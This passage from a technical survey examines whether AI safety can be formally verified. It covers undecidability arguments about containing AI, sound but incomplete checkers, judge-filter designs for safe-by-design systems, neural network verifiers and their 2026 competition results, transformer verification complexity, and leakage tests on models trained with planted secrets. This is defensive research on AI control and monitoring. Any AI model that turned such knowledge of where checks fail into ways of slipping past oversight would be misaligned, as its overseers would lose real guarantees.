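This reply is right but incomplete for programs that run other programs. Suppose an assistant runs any program a user sends it and does something harmful if that program stops. The assistant is one particular program, yet no algorithm can decide, for every input, whether it will do harm. CSER answers that engineers can design an AI not to run arbitrary subroutines. They could also limit how long it runs them, or prevent the result from triggering anything dangerous. We can still tell that the assistant is not safe on all inputs, because someone could send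 it a program that stops.

Alfonseca and colleagues used the Busy Beaver problem to illustrate how hard containment would be. The problem concerns Turing machines with two symbols and n internal states that start on a blank tape. Among the machines that stop, S(n) is the largest number of steps any of them takes. As with the longest running times in the previous section, an algorithm that computed S(n) for every n would solve the halting problem, so none exists. In 2021, mathematicians knew S(n) only up to n = 4, and there were about 40 five-state machines that nobody had proved to run forever.

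Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, have since proved that S(5) = 47,176,870. There are about 17 trillion five-state machines, but the researchers covered every case by determining whether 181,385,789 of them stop. General methods settled all but 13 of these, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 enters an endless loop only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps. The researchers checked the whole proof with Coq, a program that verifies formal proofs. So although the halting problem is undecidable, people have solved it for every five-state machine that starts on a blank tape.

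It can be much harder to determine whether a larger machine stops. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that stops only if some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes, which would disprove Goldbach's conjecture. Determining whether this machine stops would therefore settle the conjecture. Another machine, with 748 states, stops only if ZF set theory (ZFC without the axiom of choice) is inconsistent. If ZF is consistent, the machine never stops, but ZF can't prove that it never stops.

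People built both of those machines to encode hard questions, and CSER maintains that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. But Blanchard and colleagues believe that some six-state machines are mathematically hard even though nobody designed them to be. This somewhat weakens CSER's reply for trained models, which nobody writes by hand.

### A checker that may answer "don't know"

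Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that always gives a yes-or-no answer and is always right. It allows a sound but incomplete checker, which sometimes answers "don't know".

For example, a simple termination checker might take functions on the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on that use ordinary arithmetic and may call themselves. It accepts a function if each call the function makes to itself is on a smaller number. Otherwise, it returns "don't know".

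| Function | Always stops? | Checker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| f(0) = 1, and f(n) = n × f(n − 1) for n above 0 | yes | accept |
| f(n) = f(n + 1) | no | don't know |
| f(n) = f(n + 1) for n below 10, and f(n) = n otherwise | yes | don't know |

The checker is sound because a whole number can't keep getting smaller forever without falling below 0. It is incomplete because it does not accept the third function, which counts up to 10 and stops. A programmer could instead write "return the larger of n and 10", which gives the same answers without any calls. One could also improve the checker to detect that 10 − n gets smaller with each call.

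No improvement can make such a checker complete for a full programming language. The previous section's argument about provably total functions also applies to the programs a sound checker accepts, so at least one total computable function has no program that the checker accepts. The checker is still useful because programmers can usually write what they need in a form it accepts.

The Busy Beaver researchers used many such checkers, which Blanchard, Deka and colleagues (2025) call deciders in *Turing machines deciders, part I*. Each decider returns "halt", "nonhalt" or "unknown". Most of the deciders in the final proof look for a set of configurations (the machine's state together with the contents of its tape) that includes the starting one. The machine must not stop in any of these configurations, and every step from one must lead to a configuration in the set. If a decider finds such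 a set, the machine never stops. If it doesn't, the researchers can run another decider.

Alfonseca and colleagues write that, at best, any test for harmful machines will have a small but positive error rate. But all the errors can be refusals to approve harmless machines, just as the termination checker errs only by rejecting functions that do terminate. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many useful systems the test rejects, which Rice's theorem does not determine.

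### Testing inputs and reading the program

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable (able to finish in polynomial time) at once. A verifier can have any two of these properties.

One of the argument's two parts is that a sound and complete verifier can't be tractable. For systems that can carry out any computation, this follows from Rice's theorem. Agarwal notes that the theorem does not strictly apply to deployed language models, because they have limited context and numerical precision. For these models, Agarwal relies instead on results about how long it takes to verify neural networks in the worst case.

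A sound and tractable verifier also can't be complete. Agarwal's example is a system that takes a number between 0 and 1 and returns 1 if the number is above some threshold, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Two systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same answers on every input outside the range between those thresholds, but only the first is aligned. If a verifier tries only inputs outside this range, it can't approve the first system without also approving the second. Any finite set of tests leaves some gap like this.

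This proves a limit on testing, but a formal verifier can also read the program. In this example, it could look up the threshold and compare it with 0.05. Agarwal assumes that a fast verifier can only try inputs, so this part of the argument does not apply to formal verification in general.

Agarwal's experiment used a verifier that does read the program. Agarwal trained a small network with two inputs to give an output of at least 0.5 throughout a square region. The verifier uses the network's weights to calculate a range that must contain all its outputs over a whole area, which covers infinitely many inputs at once. It certified areas of up to 49 per cent of the square. From 64 per cent upwards, the range was too wide to be conclusive. Agarwal takes this as confirmation of the theorem, but the theorem's proof does not cover this verifier. The network was also only 95 per cent accurate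 on a grid of test points, so it may not have met the requirement everywhere.

### Complex outputs

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that even verifying single outputs has limits. A case here consists of an input, an output and a policy that the output must satisfy. Hasan proves that, for any sound formal system and any large enough n, the system cannot prove that any particular case both satisfies the policy and has Kolmogorov complexity above n.

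This is correct, but it doesn't depend on the policy. Chaitin showed that the system can't prove that the complexity of anything in particular is above n, so it can't prove this together with any other claim. Hasan concludes that no verifier can certify all the compliant cases above a given complexity, but this doesn't follow, because a verifier only has to prove that a case satisfies the policy, not how complex it is. If the policy is that the output must begin with a 0, for example, a verifier can certify every compliant output by checking its first symbol, even though most outputs of a million random symbols have a complexity close to a million.

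Hasan sensibly recommends that AI systems attach a proof of compliance to each output, but Hasan's conclusion would undermine this advice. Whoever checks the proofs must also use some formal system, and if that system had no proof of compliance, the AI could not attach one.

### Finite machines

Every real computer has finite memory, so the halting problem for it is decidable in principle. A machine with M bits of memory has at most 2ᴹ states. If it runs for more steps than that without new input, it must have returned to an earlier state and will loop forever. If a program always stops and its inputs are L bits long, we can also check its output on all 2ᴸ inputs.

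Such a check is usually far too slow, as the previous section showed for inputs of only 100 bits. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, compares the problem to chess, which is finite but has around 10⁴⁴ positions. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that verifying an AI system's safety is coNP-complete. If that is right, under a standard conjecture no algorithm can verify safety quickly in every case.

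Finite memory therefore does not make verification practical. But these objections concern exhaustive checks and worst cases, and a particular program can still be easy to verify. Suppose a program does a complicated calculation and then, as its last step, replaces any result above 100 with 100. We don't need to examine the calculation to see that the program never returns more than 100.

Gumbau Mezquita adds that engineers would need a guarantee for every possible finite machine. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. But this result too concerns all statements at once, so mathematicians can still prove many individual statements about finite structures of every size.

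### Building from provable parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that nobody can verify arbitrary AI systems and propose building systems that are safe by design. Engineers would start with a few components proven to have the required property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. They could build infinitely many systems this way, all with that property.

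Whether a combination of programs still meets a requirement depends on the operation used to combine them. Suppose two programs never return more than 100. A program that runs both and returns the smaller result also never returns more than 100, but one that adds their results could return up to 200.

Melo and colleagues also describe a filter that can make a wide range of programs safe. A second program, the judge, checks each output before the system releases it. If the judge rejects the output, the system returns a harmless default answer that the judge is known to accept. Every output the combined system releases therefore passes the judge's check, regardless of how the original program works.

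Alfonseca and colleagues object that restricting the class of programs is no use for superintelligence, because it must be general to help with problems such as epidemics and climate change. Restrictions can exclude some computable functions, as the previous section showed for languages in which every program stops, but the filter excludes none that a safe program computes. If a program already satisfies the judge on every input, adding the filter does not change its answers. So for any requirement that a judge can check one output at a time, every safe program has a provably safe version that gives the same answers more slowly, even though Rice's theorem prevents us from recognising all the safe programs.

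Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. Whether an action harms someone often depends on what happens afterwards, and a program may be unable to determine that from the action alone.

Melo and colleagues also want every AI system to be certain to stop, because a judge can't check an output that never arrives. A language model that always finishes its answer may still run forever when used as an agent in a loop, so they suggest ending the loop after a fixed number of steps. They claim that guaranteed halting also makes other properties decidable. This is true if there are finitely many possible inputs, but not in general. For example, for any program p, we can write a second program that takes a number n, runs p for n steps, and returns 1 if p has stopped by then and 0 if not. The second program always stops, but it returns 0 on every input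 only if p never stops, so deciding whether it always returns 0 is as hard as the halting problem. They acknowledge that a decidable property may still take too long to check, and that a system that always stops is not necessarily aligned.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that such guarantees can't last if a system rewrites itself. He uses Rice's theorem to prove that, for certain rules by which programs modify themselves, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next change will leave its safety status the same. He concludes that nobody can certify the lasting safety of a system until its behaviour stops changing.

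This conclusion doesn't follow, because a particular system may change in a predictable way. Suppose a program is safe if it always returns 0 or 1. Under the self-modification rule, each new version first calculates the old version's answer to 0. If that answer is 0, the new version returns 2 on every input, which is unsafe. Otherwise, it keeps the old answer to 0 and answers each larger number x as the old version answered x − 1. This rule meets the conditions of Gumbau Mezquita's theorem. If the first version returns 1 on input 0 and 0 on all other inputs, the second returns 1 on inputs 0 and 1, the third on inputs 0, 1 and 2, and so on. The program's behaviour never stops changing, but a short proof by induction shows that every version is safe.

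For less predictable systems, engineers could require a proof that each new version is safe before it replaces the old one. Gumbau Mezquita objects that any supervisor able to audit a general AI would have to be a general AI too, and would need its own supervisor. But if the AI has to supply the proof, the supervisor can be a small, simple program that only checks it.

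## Verifying a trained network

The undecidability results above depend on programs that can run forever, but a feed-forward neural network always stops after passing its input through a fixed number of layers, with a fixed amount of arithmetic in each. For many such networks, an algorithm can decide whether the output meets a requirement for every input in a continuous range, although it may take far too long.

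### Linear pieces

Each unit in a feed-forward network takes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant and applies a simple function to the result. Much of the work on verification concerns the ReLU (rectified linear unit) function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. A ReLU unit is on if the number it applies this function to is positive, and off otherwise. If we fix which units are on, every output becomes a weighted sum of the network's inputs plus a constant. The inputs that produce a given pattern of on and off units are the solutions of a list of linear inequalities. A network with n ReLU units has at most 2ⁿ patterns, so the function it computes consists of finitely many linear pieces.

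Linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear function under linear inequalities, finds the largest value an output can reach on each piece. A verifier that does this for every piece is sound and complete for requirements such as "the output is at most 1" or "the correct label scores higher than every other label".

For example, take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and suppose that y must be at most 1. The requirement holds because y is the absolute value of x. The cheapest way to look for a proof is to calculate the range of each unit from the ranges of the units before it. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU(−x), so y lies between 0 and 2. These interval bounds are correct, but they don't prove the requirement, because they ignore the fact that both units depend on the same x and can't both equal 1. Splitting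 on the sign of x gives a proof:

| Case | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x from 0 to 1 | x | 0 | x | 1 |
| x from −1 to 0 | 0 | −x | −x | 1 |

Checking every piece this way is infeasible for a network with hundreds of units, so verifiers first try to tighten the bounds without splitting. Linear bound propagation bounds each unit's output between straight lines instead of fixed numbers. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (1 + x)/2, the line joining its values at the two ends, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and shows that y is at most 1.

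Some verifiers use zonotopes for the same purpose. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as a list of quantities that share the same sources of variation, which preserves the dependences between units. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that linear layers transform a zonotope exactly, while at each nonlinear unit the verifier substitutes a linear approximation and adds an interval that covers the error. In the example, ReLU(x) becomes x/2 + 1/4, with an error of up to 1/4 either way, and ReLU(−x) becomes −x/2 + 1/4, with a separate error of the same size. Their sum is between 0 and 1, which again proves the requirement.

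### Branch and bound

Linear bounds can also be too loose. Let y = ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 1/2), again for x between −1 and 1, and suppose y must be at most 0.6. The true maximum is 0.5, at x = 1/2. To bound y from above, we need a line above the first unit and a line below the second. For the first we can use (1 + x)/2 as before. For the second, any line a(x − 1/2) with a between 0 and 1 works. The best choice, a = 1/4, proves only that y is at most 0.75.

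We now split on the sign of x. If x is 0 or less, both units return 0, so y is 0. If x is between 0 and 1, the first unit returns x, and choosing a = 1/2 for the second gives a bound of x − (x − 1/2), which is 0.5. The requirement therefore holds in both cases, without splitting on the second unit.

In branch and bound, the verifier calculates bounds on the network's output for the whole range of inputs and stops if they prove the requirement. Otherwise it splits the problem, either by considering separately the cases where an undecided unit is on and off or by dividing the range of one input, and repeats the calculation for each part. It also searches for an input that breaks the requirement, since one such input disproves it. For a ReLU network, splitting on units always ends with a definite answer, because linear programming is exact once every unit is fixed as on or off.

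A unit that stays on, or stays off, for every input in the range does not need to be split into two cases. The smaller the range, the more units behave this way, so a requirement about tiny changes to one photograph can be easy to prove even for a large network.

In the worst case, the number of parts still grows exponentially. According to the lecture slides *Neural Network Verification by Abstract Interpretation*, Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, and it is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be translated into it. Strictly, the NP-complete problem is to find an input that breaks the requirement, which anyone can check by running the network. Proving that no such input exists is coNP-complete, the same difficulty that Yao claims for verifying AI systems.

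The proof translates the satisfiability problem into a question about a network. Suppose one condition in a formula is that a is true, b is true, or c is false. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(c − a − b) returns 1 if this condition fails and 0 if it holds. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of all such units, so it equals 1 exactly when every condition holds. To rule out fractional inputs, a second output adds up x − ReLU(2x − 1) over every variable x. Each term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. An input that makes the first output 1 and the second 0 exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

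In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that four verifiers gave the right answer for every one of 100 networks that encode formulas with up to 100 variables. NP-completeness, like the worst-case results in the previous section, doesn't make any particular network hard to verify.

### Collision-avoidance networks

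The standard test case comes from ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It uses 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units in six layers. Five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, and the lowest of five outputs determines the advice. Katz and colleagues stated ten properties that the networks should have. Researchers check four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 tasks.

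A network with 300 units could have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The first verification attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, verifiers had 116 seconds for each task. Three of them solved all 186 tasks, proving that the property holds in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 47. Many tasks took the winner only about two seconds.

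The results of SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that the competition includes for comparison, show the value of splitting. It searches for counterexamples and calculates linear bounds but never splits, and it proved only 54 of the 139 properties.

### The 2026 competition

In July 2026, the organisers of VNN-COMP tested 13 verifiers on computers of equal cost. Each task consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier earned 10 points for a correct answer, earned nothing for "don't know" and lost 150 for an incorrect answer. The main part of the competition had 3,373 tasks on 467 networks. The table gives the results of the top four verifiers, in order, and of SuperSimple, which came ninth.

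| Verifier | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved about 94 per cent of the tasks. It combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound, adjusts slopes such as a in the example above to make the bounds as tight as possible, and runs on graphics processors.

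Many of the properties concern local robustness. (A later section considers whether that is the right property to check.) Others are closer to what an engineer would want to know. In one set of tasks, the verifier must determine whether a network that plans electricity generation can exceed the power grid's limits by more than a set amount. In another, a network that estimates the size of a database query's result must return a larger number for a larger query.

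The number of parameters (the weights and constants that training adjusts) is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify:

| Networks | Parameters | Tasks | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| Traffic-sign networks with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 36 |
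| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

The tasks for VGG-16, by far the largest of these networks, range from changing a single pixel to changing all of them. For the traffic-sign networks, all 36 solved tasks were solved by finding a counterexample, and nobody proved any property. The teams that proposed the tasks made some sets difficult on purpose, for example by leaving out CIFAR-100 and vision transformer tasks that simple linear bounds already solve.

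Larger networks need more memory to verify. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard programs for bound propagation must fit all the weights and bound coefficients on one graphics processor. They adapted two techniques for training large models so that several processors can share the work.

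### Can we trust the verifiers?

A verifier based on a sound method can still be unsound, because its code may contain bugs. Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one incorrect answer, and one of them, Agate, gave 955. These incorrect answers include missing and invalid counterexamples, which are less dangerous than false proofs. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a late bug in how it reported counterexamples.

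The competition can expose a false proof only if another verifier finds a counterexample. SobolBox samples many inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs and, if it finds no violation, reports that the property holds. Its developer describes these reports as unsound, but the organisers counted 204 of them as correct. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 tasks on the vision transformers, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. ACT scored full marks because nobody had a counterexample, but Ladner and colleagues warn that this set of tasks may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere.

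The organisers therefore include 60 tasks on networks in which a designer has hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find. α,β-CROWN made its only mistake on one of these tasks.

Vibecheck, which came second, makes the question of trust more pressing because AI wrote most of its code. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The year before, when Vibecheck did not yet exist, NeuralSAT came second, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026, Vibecheck solved 471 more tasks than NeuralSAT, made no known errors, and scored best on the networks with hidden counterexamples.

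This is good evidence that Vibecheck is reliable, but it is the kind of evidence that testing provides. A certificate for each proof would give a stronger guarantee, no matter who or what wrote the verifier. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring such certificates is a longer-term goal of the competition.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

How a network is built affects how easy it is to verify, even if its outputs stay the same. In the first example, interval bounds could not prove that y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is at most 1. We can add one more unit and return 1 − ReLU(1 − y) instead. For x between −1 and 1, the output is the same, but interval bounds can now prove that it is at most 1. This works because a ReLU unit never returns less than 0, so 1 minus its output is never more than 1.

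In certified training, developers look for weights that make such proofs possible. Training rewards the network for both correct answers and tight bounds on its outputs. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes theoretical results showing that suitable networks exist even for interval bounds, but notes that the known construction probably grows exponentially with the size of the input domain.

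Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, tested six image classifiers that he had trained in this way. For each network, he gave α,β-CROWN 10,000 robustness tasks and up to 1,000 seconds per task. The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks, about 5 per cent. The table shows the results for the four networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly and the verifier proves robust.

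| Network | Allowed change to each colour value | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

In the first two rows, the standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wide one might be more robust, because the verifier ran out of time on some tasks. If the networks were robust on every task that timed out, the wide one would reach 74.6 per cent and the standard one 72.6 per cent.

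In the last two rows, larger guarantees come with lower accuracy. These networks mislabel more than 40 per cent of ordinary photographs, and the verifier can prove robustness for only about a third of all the images.

Kaulen selected 60 of the tasks for the competition, including 18 that had timed out. The winner solved 38 of the 60 and Vibecheck solved 33.

### Proofs about real numbers, programs that round

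Most verifiers reason about networks as if computers calculated with exact real numbers. In practice, computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so they round the result of each operation. The program that runs is therefore slightly different from the network in the proof.

Suppose a network adds 100,000,000 to its input and then subtracts it again. In exact arithmetic, the output equals the input, so we can prove that an input of 1 gives an output of 1. But in the common 32-bit floating-point format, the representable numbers around 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so the computer rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000 and the output is 0.

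Such large numbers are unusual in a trained network, but small rounding errors can still change an answer when two scores are almost equal. The order of operations also affects the rounding error. If the computer in the example subtracts 100,000,000 from itself before adding the input, it gets the right answer. Graphics processors often compute long sums in an order that depends on the hardware and on how many inputs they process at once.

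In *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) tested language models that they had trained on planted secrets. They checked 48 combinations of a secret and a model by running a complete set of prompts. In one case, running the prompts in batches instead of one at a time changed whether the model leaked the secret. When they repeated the one-at-a-time runs in the same order, they got the same outputs every time.

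The VNN-COMP organisers changed their rules in 2026 because of rounding. They had allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so one verifier could correctly prove a property while another earned points for an input that broke it only within the tolerance. Now a counterexample can overrule a proof only if it breaks the property with no tolerance when the organisers run the network on a fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this software also rounds, so borderline cases could give different results elsewhere.

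One solution is to include rounding in the proof. The verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and widens the bounds to cover the network's own rounding errors. PyRAT's developers say it is sound for floating-point arithmetic in this sense when it runs on an ordinary processor. A proof that covers rounding must either fix the order of operations or allow for every order the hardware might use.

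### Transformers and unlimited text

Language models are transformers, which are harder to verify than ReLU networks. A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) in a sequence as a vector, a list of numbers. In each layer, attention heads combine information from different positions. For each position, a head scores every other position by multiplying two vectors that both depend on the input, then takes an average weighted by these scores. The usual weighting, softmax, makes each weight proportional to e raised to the power of the score.

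Because a transformer uses products and exponentials, it doesn't consist of finitely many linear pieces. Verifiers can still bound its outputs from above and below. The bigger theoretical difference is that many studies of transformers allow inputs of any length.

These studies usually examine whether a transformer accepts any input at all, which logicians call the emptiness problem. Many safety questions can be stated this way. If accepting an input means that the model does something forbidden, the model is safe exactly when it accepts no input.

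Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, prove that emptiness is undecidable even for softmax transformers with only two attention layers and no information about token order. The proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to determine whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can do this for every equation.

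A transformer can accept a text exactly when its letter counts solve an equation such as x² − 2y² = 1, where x is the number of a's and y the number of b's. An attention head that gives every position the same weight calculates the fraction of tokens that are a's, and another can do the same for b's. In the next layer, each a can contribute the fraction of b's and every other token 0, so the average is the product of the two fractions. The squares are calculated the same way. A text with three a's and two b's is accepted, since 9 − 8 = 1. An algorithm that could decide whether a transformer accepts any text at all (the emptiness problem) could therefore decide whether any given equation of this kind has a whole-number solution.

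The theorem requires texts of unlimited length and numbers whose precision increases with the length, although the number of digits need only grow with the logarithm of the length. Other assumptions make the problem decidable but still extremely hard.

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, study unique-hard-attention transformers. Each head in these transformers copies information from the single position with the highest score, rather than averaging over positions, and breaks ties by choosing the leftmost or rightmost position. Emptiness, the problem of deciding whether such a transformer rejects every text, is EXPSPACE-complete. An algorithm can solve it with memory that grows exponentially with the size of the transformer, and no algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case. The problem is this hard because a small transformer of this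 kind can check a count up to 2 to the power 2ᴺ, where N grows with its size. This limit is about 18 billion billion when N = 6, so the shortest text the transformer accepts can be extremely long.

Bergsträßer and colleagues show that the result also holds when every number has a fixed number of bits, provided the order of operations is fixed.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) show in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* that emptiness is decidable for fixed-width arithmetic more generally, with either softmax or hard attention. If the transformer's designer can choose any way of representing positions, the problem is NEXPTIME-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore solve it. This is proven, whereas the corresponding claim about NP-hard problems depends on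 the conjecture that P ≠ NP.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange also limit the length of the text:

| Transformers | Length of text | Does the transformer accept anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, precision grows with length | unlimited | undecidable |
| Unique hard attention | unlimited | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Fixed-width arithmetic | unlimited | decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| A broad class of transformers | at most n tokens | NP-complete |

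Deployed language models use fixed-width arithmetic and can read only a limited number of tokens at once, so the last row is the closest match. In theory, then, verifying one run of a language model is about as hard as verifying a ReLU network. This helps little in practice, because language models are far larger than the networks in the competition and n can be a million. The result also assumes that a single text can be checked in a manageable time, and measures how the difficulty grows with n.

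### Limited prompts

Feng and Stiller ask whether any prompt up to a given length makes a model reveal a secret. If the model's answers are not random, finding such a prompt is NP-complete and certifying that there is none is coNP-complete. They also identify a type of transformer that is easy to certify, which shows where some of the difficulty comes from.

Suppose a model with a single attention head chooses between two answers, one of which is forbidden. It gives the forbidden answer if b + A/B is positive, where b is a constant and A and B are sums with one term for each token. Since B is always positive, b + A/B is positive exactly when bB + A is. This expression is also a sum with one term per token, so we can maximize it by choosing the token with the largest term at each position. If this maximum is not positive, no prompt makes the model give the forbidden answer.

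With two heads, the condition contains two fractions with different denominators. Multiplying by both denominators produces products of sums, so the worst token for one position depends on the tokens in the others, and exact certification is coNP-complete. With one head, exact certification stays easy even if the head comes after layers in which each position depends on only a few neighbouring tokens. It is also coNP-complete with two layers that each have one head attending to the whole text.

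An auditor can try every prompt when there are few enough. In the experiment with planted secrets, each set contained 4,096 prompts, and 30 combinations of a secret and a model leaked on at least one of them. Feng and Stiller calculated that an auditor who tried only 256 prompts chosen at random would, on average, miss every leak in 41 per cent of these combinations.

### GPT-type models

An ordinary language model can receive too many texts to test them all. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ texts of just 20 tokens. Some researchers look for formal guarantees instead. Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, look for guarantees against changes such as replacing words with synonyms. A verifier can let the vector for each token vary within a small region and prove that a property holds throughout the region. The proof then covers any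 replacement word whose vector lies inside that region.

The models in such proofs are often small. The vision transformers in VNN-COMP, for example, have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and label only about 60 per cent of photographs correctly. Their designers also replaced layer normalization, a usual component of transformers, with a simpler one. Even so, α,β-CROWN could prove only 123 of the 200 robustness properties within the limit of 100 seconds per property.

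Members of the NeuralSAT team have proposed ZonoGPT (2026), a way to represent sets of values that is intended for verifying large GPT models. GPT models are the transformers behind ChatGPT and its predecessors.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. The method verifies statements about attention heads in the first two of the model's 12 layers, but does not certify the text the model produces. Computing an attention score in GPT-2 involves multiplying two vectors of 768 numbers, both of which can vary. Writing this multiplication out would add about 590,000 terms to each bound. The researchers avoid doing so and can verify a sample from the first layer in about a second.

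When the inputs to the second layer could vary by only 0.001, their method proved 47.9 per cent of one type of statement, while ordinary linear bound propagation proved 0.2 per cent. Linear bounds had worked better than interval bounds on small models but worked worse on GPT-2. Success on a small transformer is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a large one.

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) bounds how much a single attention head can contribute to the difference between the scores of two possible next tokens. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 such heads. According to the paper, nobody has established how quickly the errors of the existing linear and zonotope methods shrink as the range of inputs gets smaller. That rate matters for branch and bound, which relies on the bounds getting tighter each time it splits the range.

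For some purposes, engineers may not need to verify the language model. The sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP recognise requests for medical advice, or questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and could screen messages before a chatbot answers them. Each classifier has only 128 hidden units, and α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 tasks about them, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But the proofs do not cover the much larger language model that converts each sentence into the vector of 30 numbers that the classifier receives. The proofs guarantee the right label for every point in a box around the vectors of some known rewordings, and a new rewording may fall outside the box.

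## Proving in advance that learning will succeed

The proofs in the previous section are about networks that already exist. For many simple training procedures, statisticians can also prove in advance that the resulting model will probably be accurate.

### PAC learning

Suppose an electronic component works at temperatures up to some unknown limit and fails above it. A learner receives records of whether the component worked at various temperatures and must predict whether it will work at others. One simple procedure is to guess that the limit is the highest temperature at which the component has worked.

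The resulting rule is wrong only for temperatures between the guess and the true limit. If any example falls within the band of temperatures just below the true limit that accounts for 5 per cent of all cases, the rule is wrong in at most 5 per cent of new cases. The probability that n independent examples all miss this band is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5 per cent when n = 59. So with 59 examples, there is at least a 95 per cent probability that the rule is right in at least 95 per cent of new cases. This holds wherever the limit is and however often each temperature occurs.

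A class of hypotheses is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if some learner can meet any margin of error ε with any chance of failure δ, however small. Given enough examples, the learner's error rate must, with probability at least 1 − δ, be at most ε above that of the best hypothesis in the class. The number of examples required can depend only on ε and δ, and must be enough for every possible source of data.

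The guarantee fails if new cases come from a different source. If all 59 records date from winter, they guarantee nothing about summer. The best hypothesis in the class may also be poor. If the component also fails in extreme cold, no upper limit alone predicts its behaviour well, and the learner can only do almost as well as the best upper limit. (Engineers can also estimate the error rate by testing the finished model, as a later section explains.)

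Whether a class is PAC learnable depends on how many points its hypotheses can label in every possible way. The largest such number is called the VC dimension, after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis.

| Class of hypotheses | A labelling that no hypothesis gives | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" up to some limit, "no" above it | two points: no, yes | 1 |
| "Yes" inside some interval, "no" outside | three points: yes, no, yes | 2 |
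| "Yes" on any finite set, "no" elsewhere | none | infinite |

In 1989, Anselm Blumer and colleagues proved that, under mild technical conditions, a class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. If the dimension is infinite, we can choose far more points than the learner has examples and make them all equally likely. Since every labelling of these points is possible, the labels in the sample give no information about the labels of the other points. If the VC dimension is a finite number d and some hypothesis in the class is always right, the number of examples needed is roughly proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε.

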